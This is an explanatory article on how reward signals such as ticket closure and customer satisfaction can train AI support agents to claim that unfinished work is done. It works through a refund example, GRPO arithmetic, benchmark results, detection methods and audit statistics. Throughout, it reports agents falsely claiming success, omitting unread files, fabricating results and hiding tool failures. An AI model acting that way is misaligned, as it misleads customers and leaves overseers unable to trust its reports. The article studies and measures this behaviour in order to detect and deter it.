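# How completion-based rewards teach AI agents to claim that work is done

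## Support tickets, rewards and false reports of completion

A support ticket is a company's record of one customer's request for help. It opens when the customer writes or calls, collects every message and action that follows, and closes when somebody marks it finished. AI agents now do a lot of customer support work. An agent here is a language model that can write replies and also call software tools, for example to look up an order or issue a refund. Fin, an agent that the software company Intercom sells, was handling more than two million conversations a week in March 2026, according to VentureBeat's *Intercom's new post-trained Fin Apex 1.0 beats GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6*.

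Developers can improve such agents by reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Support departments already record whether the ticket closed and whether the customer was satisfied, and either is an obvious candidate for the score. An agent can do well on either measure by telling the customer that the work is done. This is often true, but a false claim can score just as well, and training then rewards the agent for making it.

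### The life of a refund ticket

For example, a customer opens a ticket to ask for £40 back because a new kettle arrived broken. The agent looks up the order, confirms the payment and the delivery date, and finds that the shop's rules allow a refund. It calls the refund tool, which returns an error because the payment service did not respond. The agent tries again and gets the same error.

The customer has not been refunded, and the agent has to reply. It could say that the refund failed (an honest failure report) and pass the ticket to a human who can pay by another route (a handoff). Suppose it instead writes that the refund is on its way and will arrive within ten working days, and marks the ticket finished.

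Closure means marking the ticket finished, a change to one field in the ticketing system, while resolution means fixing the customer's problem, which here requires returning the £40 to the account. On an ordinary ticket the two happen close together, so there is no need to distinguish them. In this case, the agent closed the ticket after the error message without resolving the problem.

An hour later the customer receives a survey and gives five stars, because the reply was quick and friendly and everything the customer knows about the refund came from the agent. On the tenth working day the customer checks the bank account and finds nothing. Some people reply to the old message, which reopens the ticket. Others start a new conversation, phone, dispute the charge with their card company, or decide that £40 is not worth another hour. Only a reply to the old message is certain to be recorded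 on the original ticket. Companies try to detect some of the other cases by counting customers who contact them again within a set time after closure, a measure called repeat contact.

A ticket can also stay open after the problem is fixed. For example, a colleague restarts the payment service and the refund goes through, but the ticket stays open for another week. The agent gets no credit even though the problem no longer exists, but nobody is misled.

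### How training uses the score

Each attempt at a ticket leaves a trajectory, the full record of messages, tool calls and tool results. A grader gives the trajectory a numerical score, the reward. The grader may be a program, another model, a customer who leaves a rating or a human reviewer. Training then adjusts the policy, the model's way of choosing what to do next. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of agents that repair software, describes the same loop and separates rewards for intermediate steps from rewards for the final outcome. In software repair, the outcome is usually whether the code passes a set of tests, so the quality of the tests limits the quality of the reward. Closing a ticket is also an outcome, but an agent can do it without fixing the problem.

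Several of the systems below use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The method samples several attempts at one task and compares them with each other. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes the behaviour in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the agent attempts the refund ticket four times while the payment service is down, and the grader gives a reward of 1 for closing the ticket and 0 for anything else.

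| Attempt | What the agent did after the error | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retried, then handed the ticket to a human | 0 | −0.58 |
| 2 | Wrote that the refund was on its way and closed the ticket | 1 | +1.73 |
| 3 | Told the customer that the refund had failed and left the ticket open | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Handed the ticket to a human at once | 0 | −0.58 |

The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the three honest attempts get negative advantages and the false one gets a positive advantage. The rarer the reward is within the group, the larger this positive advantage becomes. If a fraction *p* of the group earns the reward, each of those attempts gets an advantage of √((1−*p*)/*p*), so a single false report rewarded among sixteen attempts would get about 3.9. When only the final outcome is rewarded, that advantage applies to the whole trajectory,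 including the sensible order lookup at the start.

If all four attempts had earned 0, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the ticket. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, says that the method samples many answers and chooses the best, so it cannot build on a success rate of 0%. This ticket is set up so that no attempt really succeeds, which means training can build only on the ones that falsely claim success. The guide also advises developers to make tasks guess-proof, so that a lucky guess cannot earn a higher reward, and a false closing message is much like a guess that always earns the reward.

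When the refund tool works, an attempt that issues the refund also closes the ticket and earns 1, so a false report earns no more than a real refund. Whether false reports earn more across a mix of tickets therefore depends on how many tickets the agent cannot complete and how often somebody catches a false report before the reward becomes final.

### What counts as a false completion report

A false completion report is an agent's statement that it has done the work when its own record or the state of the system shows that it has not. The definition applies regardless of what the model intends, or whether it intends anything.

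Agents also make false reports of completion outside support work. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, relates a case from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which a user gave Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code 80 files to check and fix. The agent reported that all 80 were done and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11. Nolan also recalls that OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its coding agent Codex would sometimes claim to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks, including modifying code that did not exist. Russell's story is second-hand, and neither case shows how often this happens or why. The first does show why a false claim can be hard to catch, since the agent supplied a full report to support it.

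Three other kinds of error are easy to confuse with it.

An honest mistake is wrong work that the agent reports truthfully. For example, the agent refunds the toaster instead of the kettle and writes that it refunded the toaster, so its report matches the record. A case is harder to classify when the refund tool returns a success message but the payment never reaches the database. If the agent then says it issued the refund, its statement is false, and a state check (a test of the system itself, which ignores what the agent wrote) will flag it. The statement therefore meets the definition of a false report of completion, even though nothing in the trajectory contradicted it and the tool was at fault. To judge whether training has gone wrong, evaluators should count such cases separately, which requires reading the trajectory as well as running the state check.

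Support developers use "factual hallucination" to mean a claim about the product, the rules or the customer's account that the evidence does not support, such as that refunds take three days when the shop's documents list ten. A false completion report is about the agent's own work, and this difference affects what a safeguard can catch. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) trained a support agent at the company T-Tech and measured how many of its text answers made unsupported claims, distorted the evidence or broke a response rule. All seven of the agent's tools were read-only, so it could look up records but not issue refunds, and it had far less completed work to misreport. A low hallucination rate is a good sign about such an agent's answers, but it is only weak evidence of how an agent with a refund tool would describe a failed refund.

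Sycophancy means echoing the user's view, as when a customer insists that the kettle is still under warranty and the agent agrees against the evidence. What the agent says then depends on what the customer believes, whereas it can send the false refund message even if the customer has no opinion. Both behaviors can have the same cause, since both may please whoever gives the rating.

### Who uses these signals

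Developers were training support software on customer feedback well before language-model agents arrived. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues, 2019) describes Microsoft's Virtual Agent, which learned when to offer a solution and when to ask a clarifying question. The team logged which option the customer clicked, whether the customer asked for a human, and how the customer answered a question such as "Did this solve your problem?" The yes-or-no answer was the main reward. The team monitored requests for a human but did not optimise for them. The bot had little room to report completion falsely, because the part under training could only trigger a ready-made solution, ask a question or give up. Today's agents can write their own messages, including ones about refunds, so the same yes-or-no answer is a riskier reward than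 it was in 2019.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, go further in this direction. Working at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, they trained an agent with a modified form of GRPO against simulated customers, each played by a language model with a set personality and set demands. When the conversation ends, the simulated customer gives a satisfaction score based on whether the problem seems resolved and on the customer's final mood. That score is the session reward. The agent also earns credit at each turn for following service principles, and it pays a penalty for costly decisions such as compensation. The penalty deserves a second look. Paying compensation lowers the reward and a contented customer raises it, so an agent that promised compensation and never paid it would come out ahead, if the simulated customer took the promise at face value.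 (Gao and colleagues do write of "false successes", but they mean real fixes that cost too much.)

Commercial vendors have a further reason to count finished tickets, because many of them charge by the ticket. They call these tickets "resolutions", but the word often means something closer to closure. Intercom charges $0.99 for each resolution by its AI agent, Fin. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom counts a resolution when the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Intercom calls the second case an assumed resolution. It includes frustrated customers who walk away, unless Fin detects the frustration and escalates to a human. It can also include customers who ask for a person, if Fin is set to collect information first and they stop responding.

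Some of the rules favour the customer. Silence after a clarifying question does not count, and Intercom does not charge when a Procedure (a configured multi-step task) fails to finish. If the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period, Intercom deducts the charge. In the kettle case, it would deduct the charge if the customer replied on the tenth working day, but the rule does not mention customers who phone instead.

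Since May 2026, Zendesk, another support-software company, has treated silence as only the first step in counting a request as resolved. After 72 hours without a follow-up, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the agent dealt with the request. Zendesk bills for conversations that pass, which it calls "verified resolutions", but not for those that fail, which it calls "contained resolutions". This is stricter than relying on silence alone, but the judgment is still based on the conversation, where a false refund message looks just like a true one. The 72 hours would also run out long before the kettle customer had any reason to complain. According to Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026), the automated resolution rate on its dashboards used to include only verified resolutions but now also includes contained ones, so the rate may rise with no change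 in the agent.

Sierra, a third vendor, agrees with each client in advance on what counts as a paid outcome, and usually charges nothing for an escalation. Its *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* gives no general rule for when a customer stops replying.

The definition of success can double an agent's reported success rate. Outlearn, a smaller vendor, recounted the outcomes of 29,003 of its own conversations from October 2025 to August 2026. The agent had closed 46% without a human and handed 6% to one. In the remaining 48%, the visitor left or stopped after a quick answer. Counting all of those as successes would raise the rate from 46% to 94%. Some of those visitors surely got what they came for, and one vendor's customers may not resemble another's. The 46% may also include unsolved problems, since it counts only whether the agent closed the conversation.

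At Intercom, the billing rule is close to being a training reward. Intercom's *Was that helpful?* names resolution rate as the main measure of Fin's performance and notes that detecting resolutions accurately directly affects revenue. Fergal Reid, the company's chief AI officer, told the podcast Chain of Thought in February 2026 that his team had built a "resolution model" to stand in for the signal from real customers, and that its output feeds into their reinforcement learning. Other inputs include checks on length and formatting and evaluations by other language models. The following month, Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* (2026) reported that its own model, Apex, was answering practically all of Fin's English chat and email conversations. VentureBeat described Apex's training as reinforcement learning grounded in real resolution outcomes. For Apex 2.0, Fin's model page reports an 8.6%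 gain in confirmed resolutions. This figure is the better one to quote because it excludes silent exits.

Support agents can be trained without rewarding closure. Stoianov and colleagues also used GRPO, but they based the reward on whether the evidence the agent had retrieved supported its factual claims, and used closure as a measure in the live test. They tracked repeat contact separately because closure does not necessarily mean resolution. Over eight days, with about 17,500 conversations in each arm, the share that closed without a human rose from 63.3% under the old scripted bot to 80.8% under the new agent. Repeat contact within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%. It should have risen if most of the extra closures had left the customer's problem unresolved. But 28.9% is still high, even allowing for people who returned with a new question, and the closure rate alone would not have shown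 it.

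## Measuring how often an agent's reports are false

Repeat contact is only an indirect sign of false reports. To measure them directly, an evaluator has to compare what the agent reported with what happened. The evaluator has to decide what counts as done, find evidence that does not depend on the agent's words, classify the final report, choose a denominator for the rate, and check enough tickets. The choice of denominator alone can change the rate almost sixfold.

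### What counts as done

The definition should be specific enough that someone who has never seen the conversation can apply it. For the kettle ticket, "done" could mean that the payment system shows a £40 refund to the card the customer paid with. The evaluator also needs to judge whether the work is right separately from whether the agent did the work it reported.

*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) describes a small task in which an agent has to reconcile a list of orders. For each order, the agent looks up the delivery records, writes down the outcome and the quantity delivered, and cites the records it used. It then submits a report, and a visible score shows the share of orders in the report that it marked complete. Two tools are deliberately lax. One lets the agent mark an order complete without working on it, and the other lets it drop orders from the report.

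Kezendirane scripted three runs on the same six orders, each ending with a perfect visible score but only three correct orders. In the first, the agent works through all six orders but gets two quantities wrong and leaves evidence out of another entry. It did the work, but its report overstates how accurate that work is. In the second, the agent reconciles three orders and marks all six complete, which is a false completion report. In the third, it reconciles three orders and drops the others. That report is literally true, since every order still in it is finished, but it would badly mislead a manager who asked for six.

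The final records show the same shortfall in all three cases, so Kezendirane tells them apart by replaying the log and making one repair at a time. Removing the completion marks that lack evidence halves the score of the run with the false report. Restoring the dropped orders halves the score of the run that dropped them. Neither repair changes the score of the run with honest mistakes.

The same cases occur in customer support. If the customer with the kettle also asks for a new delivery address, the agent could enter the wrong street, report an update it never made, or close the ticket after mentioning only the refund.

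### Checking reports against the agent's log

A state check works well when the task changes something a program can look up. Reading a document changes nothing, so in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) relied on the log of the agent's tool calls. Their test, OverclaimBench, gives a coding agent a folder of files and asks for a one-page brief. The five scenarios are a security audit, an infrastructure review, a release check on payments software, a vetting of 240 mathematical proofs, and a sprint plan drawn from 519 documents. All the tools work, and each of the commercial models can take in all the files at once. The prompt asks the agent to say how it scoped the review and does not pressure it to exaggerate.

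A program counts a file as touched if at least one line unique to that file appeared in a tool result, which is a generous measure for the agent. If any file is untouched, a language model reads the final report and the list of untouched files, then assigns the report one of three labels. The label is "admission" if the report discloses the untouched files, "explicit overclaim" if it states that the agent read everything, and "omission" if it does neither.

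Twelve models produced 1,140 runs, 100 each except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had 40 because it refused the three code scenarios. In 774 runs, or 67.9%, the agent left at least one file untouched. In 409 of those runs the report explicitly claimed a complete review, in 213 it didn't mention the gap, and in 152 it admitted the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both the overclaims and the omissions misleading, and together these make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs. The researchers suspect that training rewards the appearance of completion, though they did not test this.

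Claude Sonnet 5 opened one proof out of 240 and reported that it had read all 240 in full. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" but didn't mention that it had left 85 of them unopened. By contrast, Claude Opus 5 said in one run that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and named 113 unread ones as the main gap in its review.

Only the overclaims are strictly false completion reports, because an omission contains no false statement. Counting omissions as well changes how the models rank. Grok-4.6 overclaimed in 9.8% of its incomplete runs, the lowest rate of the twelve models, but another 65.9% were omissions. Claude Opus 5 overclaimed in 59.0% and had no omissions, which made it the least misleading model overall. If a reward penalises only explicit false statements, an agent can still mislead by omission without being penalised, so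 an audit should count overclaims and omissions and report them separately.

Smyth and colleagues also planted serious defects in the files to see whether false claims concealed anything important. Agents that overclaimed missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. The overclaiming agents probably missed more because they had read less. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to spot it, and 1.8% when they had not. Agents that admitted a gap in their coverage missed even more defects (76.8%), but they had warned their readers.

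The model that labelled the reports gave the same verdict in all eight repeated judgments for 91.1% of the 774 runs, though it could have been consistently wrong. The bigger limitation is the choice of tasks. Smyth and colleagues used only five, and made them demanding because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the scenarios mainly against Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. A typical support ticket needs a handful of tool calls rather than work across hundreds of files, so these results are not a reason to expect that 80% of a support agent's failures would end in a misleading report.

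Developers' figures for newer models are hard to compare with these. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, but that category is much broader than false reports. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models because it more often complies when an operator instructs it to assert something false.

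According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's (2026) system card for those models gives a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work, down from 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Yet Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39% of its OverclaimBench runs. A low rate on one kind of work is poor evidence of a low rate on another, so a company that deploys a support agent will have to measure that agent's false-report rate itself.

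### False reports in customer service

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied work much closer to customer support. The main data are 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with a public leaderboard hosted by Sierra. A language model plays the customer, the agent replies and calls tools, and a program checks whether the database ends in the correct state. Agents from eight model families failed 1,730 times.

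Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been" indicated a false success, Advani's term for a false completion report. Phrases such as "I cannot", or a transfer to a human, indicated an honest failure. A message with both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
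|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

In total, agents reported 616 failures as successes. The share of failures reported this way varied by model family, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, so a model that reasons at length before answering does not necessarily report its work more accurately.

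This labelling method can count a true statement as a false success, because the state check covers the whole task, while the agent's claim may concern only one action. For example, if the agent that refunded the toaster by mistake truthfully wrote that the toaster refund "has been processed", the rule would record a false success. Such cases are probably uncommon, since a manual check of full transcripts confirmed 92 of 100 false-success labels. The ambiguous messages could affect the result more. If all 361 were false claims, the share of failed tasks with a false claim would rise from 35.6% to 56.5%.

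The telecom figure in the table may reflect a tendency for agents to make fewer false claims when somebody else can check them. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can check the state of the system independently, whereas in the airline and retail tasks only the agent can change the records. Advani offers this explanation only as a hypothesis. Telecom is the only domain of its kind in the data, it has just 15 false successes, and troubleshooting a phone differs from cancelling a flight in many other ways.

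The word patterns also suit refunds and bookings better than repairs. A false "your mobile data is working again" would match none of them and count as ambiguous. This can't explain the whole gap, because counting every ambiguous telecom message as false would raise the figure only to 21%. Testing whether the second checker matters would require running the same tasks with a customer who can check and with one who can't.

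Advani avoided the problem of wording in a second set of tasks, AppWorld, in which coding agents operate apps for email, payments, music and shopping. The agent ends a run by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, and automated tests check the result. The agent had written "success" in 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status, or 75.8%. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they wrote "success" whenever they finished, regardless of how the run had gone. This makes sense in a study of self-assessment, but it means the figure omits agents that never reported failure.

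### What happens when a tool is broken

If an agent rarely fails, an evaluator may wait a long time for enough failures to study. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 200 deliberately impossible tasks to agents based on 11 models and checked whether the final answer disclosed the problem. An agent that guessed or simulated a result still counted as honest if it said it had done so.

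| What prevented the task | Average share of runs that hid it |
|---|---|
| The file-reading tool was broken | 62.5% |
| The file did not contain the answer | 76.4% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one was nearby | 53.6% |
| There was no download tool | 72.1% |
| The file to download did not exist | 60.7% |

When the file did not exist, agents fabricated a file in 45.0% of runs. GPT-5 never hid that a file was missing, but it gave no warning in 62.5% of runs with the broken reading tool. That case is the closest match to the kettle ticket's failed refund call. An evaluator who had tested only missing files would have given GPT-5 a perfect score.

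Small changes to the instructions greatly affected how often agents hid failures. Guo and colleagues reran the two file-reading tasks on three models. The models hid the problem in 87.5% to 95% of runs when they had to answer in a fixed format, such as a multiple-choice option, and in 47.5% to 72.5% when they did not. This is a concern for anyone whose agent closes tickets by filling in a form, particularly if the form has no option for "could not do this". Telling the agents not to guess and to report problems lowered the rates by 33 to 48 percentage points, but each model still hid at least a quarter of its failures.

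Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) later gave an agent a dedicated tool for reporting failure. Unreported failures fell from 92.5% to 25.0% when the reading tool was broken, but only from 97.5% to 87.5% when the download tool was missing. Offering a way to report failure takes little effort and is clearly worth doing, but its effect depends heavily on the task.

### Choosing the denominator

Guo and colleagues' study used tasks that nobody could complete, so its rates don't measure how often a customer would receive a false report in ordinary work. The rate of false reports also depends heavily on the total an evaluator divides by, as Advani's 616 false successes show.

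| Divide 616 by | Rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 9,876 runs | 6.2% | How often does a customer receive a false report? |
| The 8,762 runs that ended in real or false success | 7.0% | How often is a report of completion false? |
| The 1,730 failures | 35.6% | When the agent fails, how often does it claim success? |

(The 7.0% assumes that every successful run ended with a claim of completion.)

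A vendor could truthfully quote 6.2% and a critic 35.6%. The overall rate is the right one for estimating harm to customers, but it is a poor guide to whether training has made an agent less honest, because it also falls when the agent fails less often.

In an experiment by Smyth and colleagues, the two kinds of rate moved in opposite directions. They ran six models with and without subagents, which are helper agents that take on part of the reading. Requiring subagents cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. Misleading reports fell from 46.0% to 30.5% of all runs, so users would have received fewer of them. But among incomplete reviews, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, meaning that an agent that fell short was more likely to hide it.

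An audit of tickets reported as done can give only the middle figure in the table. Agents that fail and are honest about it tend to hand the ticket over or leave it open, so the audit leaves those tickets out. To learn how the agent behaves when it fails, auditors also need to sample handoffs and open tickets.

### Whether a model can do the checking

Reading transcripts by hand is slow, so researchers usually have a second language model read them and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five judge models on tau2-bench with several prompts and measured their AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. No judge exceeded 0.65, and even with the full task specification, including the expected actions, the best score was 0.63.

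Confident wording seems to have raised the judges' ratings. Three judges that Advani examined rated transcripts containing claims of completion 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, regardless of the outcome. The best judge improved from 0.58 to 0.64 when Advani removed the agent's final message. Using a judge with this bias as a grader would be dangerous, because it would give the highest scores to the agents that sounded most certain.

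Simple text classifiers did better, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks outside their training data. They count words and pairs of words, give more weight to those that are rare across transcripts (a method called TF-IDF), and learn which ones accompany false successes. They probably did better mainly because they were trained on labelled examples from the same benchmark, while the judges relied on a general notion of success. But when Advani trained them on airline tasks and tested them on retail tasks, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought the simplest classifier back to 0.83.

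AUROC is the fairer way to compare Advani's classifier with the judges because it does not depend on how common false successes are in each test set. Advani also reports that when each method flags the most suspicious 10% of transcripts, the classifier catches 72% of false successes and the best judge catches 13%. But the published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the transcripts in the classifier's test and about 45% in the judge's. Even a perfect judge could catch only about 22% of the false successes in its test by flagging 10% of the transcripts.

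The other weak comparison is on AppWorld, where the best judge scored 0.54. All 200 runs in that test had failed, and the agent falsely reported "success" in half of them and honestly reported "fail" in the other half. A perfect judge would have marked every run as incomplete and so scored 0.5. The classifier's 0.95 on AppWorld also comes from comparing only failed runs, so it does not show that the classifier can tell a false "success" from a true one.

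Model judges have scored higher in other studies. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) combined Guo and colleagues' impossible tasks with similar ones that worked, and the best judge for each agent scored 0.83 to 0.84. A log that contains a tool error is probably easier to judge than one in which a database change is missing. Kezendirane asked models to spot manipulation of the visible score in the order task. On the same runs, the small Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.64 and the more capable Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.80. Only 14 runs contained manipulation, so Gemini's score is uncertain (95% interval 0.66 to 0.93). Advani's judges, which included GPT-4o and o3-mini, are also well behind current models, so 0.65 is probably not the limit for model judges.

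A better approach is to use a program for the hardest part of the judge's task. In OverclaimBench, a program determined which files the agent had opened, and the model only had to interpret the report. If a rule can detect the false report by itself, no judge is necessary. Kezendirane wrote a program that flags an agent if it marks an order complete without valid evidence or drops an unfinished order. It caught all 14 cases of manipulation and raised one false alarm among 35 honest failures. An equivalent rule for refunds would flag any message that promises money when the log contains no successful refund call. Such rules catch only what their author thought of, and Kezendirane's program missed every run in which the agent padded its report with extra orders.

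Xu and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, on the agent's activations, the internal numbers that its model computes as it processes text. The probe uses activations from the start of the task, the last few steps and the final report. It scored 0.91 to 0.93 on three small open models, better than any judge they tested. Their data contain 3,210 runs, 940 of them with false reports of completion. All the false reports came from tasks set up to fail, so the probe may have gained part of its score by recognising those tasks. It could not have relied on that alone, because honest failure reports on the same tasks counted as faithful.

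The probe's risk score was often high before the agent had written its report, so Xu and colleagues used the score to interrupt the agent and ask it to check its record. Under a neutral prompt, the share of Qwen3-8B's runs that ended in a false report fell from 73.6% to 16.4%. The method requires access to the model's activations, so a company that uses a closed model through an API would need the vendor's help.

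### How many tickets to check

Suppose auditors check 200 randomly chosen tickets that the agent reported as done and closed, and find 12 false reports. The estimate is 6%, but another 200 tickets would give a slightly different number. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty when counts are small, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

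Here *p̂* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of tickets and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p̂* = 0.06 and *n* = 200, the interval runs from about 3.5% to 10.2%. Finding 48 false reports in 800 tickets would narrow it to between 4.6% and 7.9%, so halving the width takes four times as many tickets. Even an audit of 200 tickets that finds no false reports is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.9%.

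Comparing two versions of an agent takes many more tickets. If retraining raised the rate of false reports from 6% to 9%, auditors would need about 1,200 tickets from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A monthly audit of 200 tickets would usually miss the increase, even though 50% more customers would be receiving false reports.

These calculations assume that the tickets are independent. If the payment service fails for an afternoon, dozens of false refund messages may share one cause, and auditors can learn little about the rest of the month from that day's sample. They should therefore draw tickets from many days and many kinds of request. Smyth and colleagues similarly note that in their own test, running one scenario 20 times is no substitute for testing 20 different ones.

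The sample also has to be random. Auditing only the tickets that a classifier flags finds more false reports per hour, but it overstates how common they are. If 700 of 10,000 closed tickets had false reports, a classifier that performs as well as Advani's would flag 1,000 tickets, including about 500 of the false ones, and miss about 200. An audit of the flagged tickets alone would suggest a rate of 50% when the true rate is 7%. Auditors can still use the flags if they sample randomly from both the flagged and unflagged tickets and weight each group's result by its size.

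Auditors make mistakes too, and false alarms distort the measured rate most when false reports are rare. If an auditor catches every false report but also marks 3% of the true ones as false, a measured rate of 6% corresponds to a real rate of about 3.1%, so nearly half of the reports marked false are true. A second person should recheck every ticket the first marks as false, which at these rates means only about a dozen tickets in 200.

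## Calculating whether a reward favours false reports

A designer can estimate from the reward alone whether training will favour false reports, before there is an agent whose false reports can be measured. The calculation starts when the refund has permanently failed and the agent must choose between a false completion report and an honest report.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for closing a task and *h* for honestly reporting failure or handing the task off. If the agent falsely claims the task is done, there is a probability *q* that somebody discovers this before the reward becomes final, in which case the agent gets −*c* instead of 1. The values of *h*, *q* and *c* below are illustrative and don't describe any company's system.

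### The break-even point for a false claim

A false claim earns 1 if nobody catches it and −*c* if somebody does, so on average it pays

$$(1-q)\cdot 1 + q\cdot(-c) = 1 - q(1+c)$$

Honesty pays more when *h* is larger than this, which means

$$q > \frac{1-h}{1+c}$$

| Honest report pays (*h*) | Caught claim costs (*c*) | Detection chance needed (*q*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1, and even then only a tie |
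| 0.2 | 1 | above 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 3 | above 0.2 |

The top row is the closure reward from the earlier example with four attempts. A false claim that is caught earns 0, the same as an honest report, so the agent loses nothing by making it. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a matching result for GRPO. Giving a caught cheat the same reward as an ordinary failure only removes the push towards cheating, and training pushes against cheating only if the caught cheat earns less than an ordinary failure.

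*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) derives nearly the same condition for an agent whose proposals face random audits, but also counts what the agent loses by producing each kind of report. This can matter in support work. If the reward deducts points for length, and a proper handoff note loses 0.05 more than a cheerful closing message, an *h* of 0.2 is effectively 0.15.

It is easy to overestimate *q*, because somebody has to look at the ticket and recognise the false claim before the reward is final. The kettle customer's complaint adds nothing to *q* if it arrives later. If auditors check 10% of closed tickets and recognise nine in ten of the false reports they see, *q* is 0.09. With *h* at 0.2, *c* would then have to exceed 7.9, and a penalty that large would also apply to any true report that an auditor misjudged.

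### The break-even point for giving up

Raising *h* is another way to make honesty pay, but it also makes giving up more attractive. Consider the same agent before it has tried the refund tool. Trying succeeds with chance *s* and costs *k*, which covers the extra time and tool calls. If the agent reports honestly when it fails, trying pays *s* + (1 − *s*)*h* − *k* on average, while an immediate handoff pays *h*. Trying is therefore better only when

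$$s(1-h) > k$$

The next table sets *k* to 0.1 and *c* to 1, again for illustration.

| Honest report pays (*h*) | Detection chance needed to deter false claims | Success chance needed to make trying worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | above 0.5 | above 0.1 |
| 0.2 | above 0.4 | above 0.125 |
| 0.5 | above 0.25 | above 0.2 |
| 0.8 | above 0.1 | above 0.5 |
| 0.9 | above 0.05 | above 1, so never |

At *h* = 0.8, modest checking deters false claims, but the agent gets more reward on average by handing over a ticket it has a 45% chance of fixing than by trying to fix it.

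The penalty *c* does not appear in the condition for trying, so raising it is safer than raising *h*, but only if the agent knows when it has failed. Suppose the refund tool always returns a success message, but only 70% of the payments go through. With a perfect check and *c* = 3, reporting completion gives an average reward of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. Reporting failure gives 0.2, so the agent does best by reporting failure, even though most of the refunds go through.

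Rewarding a safe alternative can also teach a model to stop attempting the task. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, trained a small network to cross solvable mazes. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, walking to an easily reached safe square earned an intermediate reward, and hitting a wall or running out of time earned 0. When the safe square earned 0.4, networks trained with GRPO and a related method called RLOO always went there and never solved a maze. With RLOO, the network rarely chose the safe square when it earned 0.1, still solved some mazes when it earned 0.2, and always chose the safe square at every tested value from 0.3 upwards. Arora and colleagues found that the network could learn something useful when the reward for the safe square was lower than the network's current success rate.

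They trace the collapse to how these methods learn. When nearly all attempts end the same way, the training signal shrinks in proportion to the share that end differently, so a network that almost always gives up gets almost no signal to try again. A support agent is somewhat better off because it can try the refund, fail and still earn *h* for reporting the failure, whereas the network earned nothing after hitting a wall. But a high *h* early in training, while the agent still fails often, risks the same collapse.

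### One training group

The formulas compare average rewards, but GRPO compares attempts within a group. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the agent makes eight attempts at the kettle ticket while the payment service is down. In two attempts, it falsely claims that the refund is on its way and earns 1 each time because nobody catches the false claim. In the other six, it admits the failure and earns 0.2 each time.

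The average reward is (2 × 1 + 6 × 0.2) / 8 = 0.4. Subtracting this from each reward gives each false claim an advantage of +0.6 and each admission an advantage of −0.2. Training therefore makes admissions less likely even though their reward is positive.

False claims do not have to increase the average reward across the whole workload for this to happen. If 5% of tickets fail and no one catches false claims, an agent that always makes them gains only 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 per ticket on average, which would hardly show on a dashboard. But GRPO compares attempts at the same ticket, so successes on other tickets do not reduce the +0.6.

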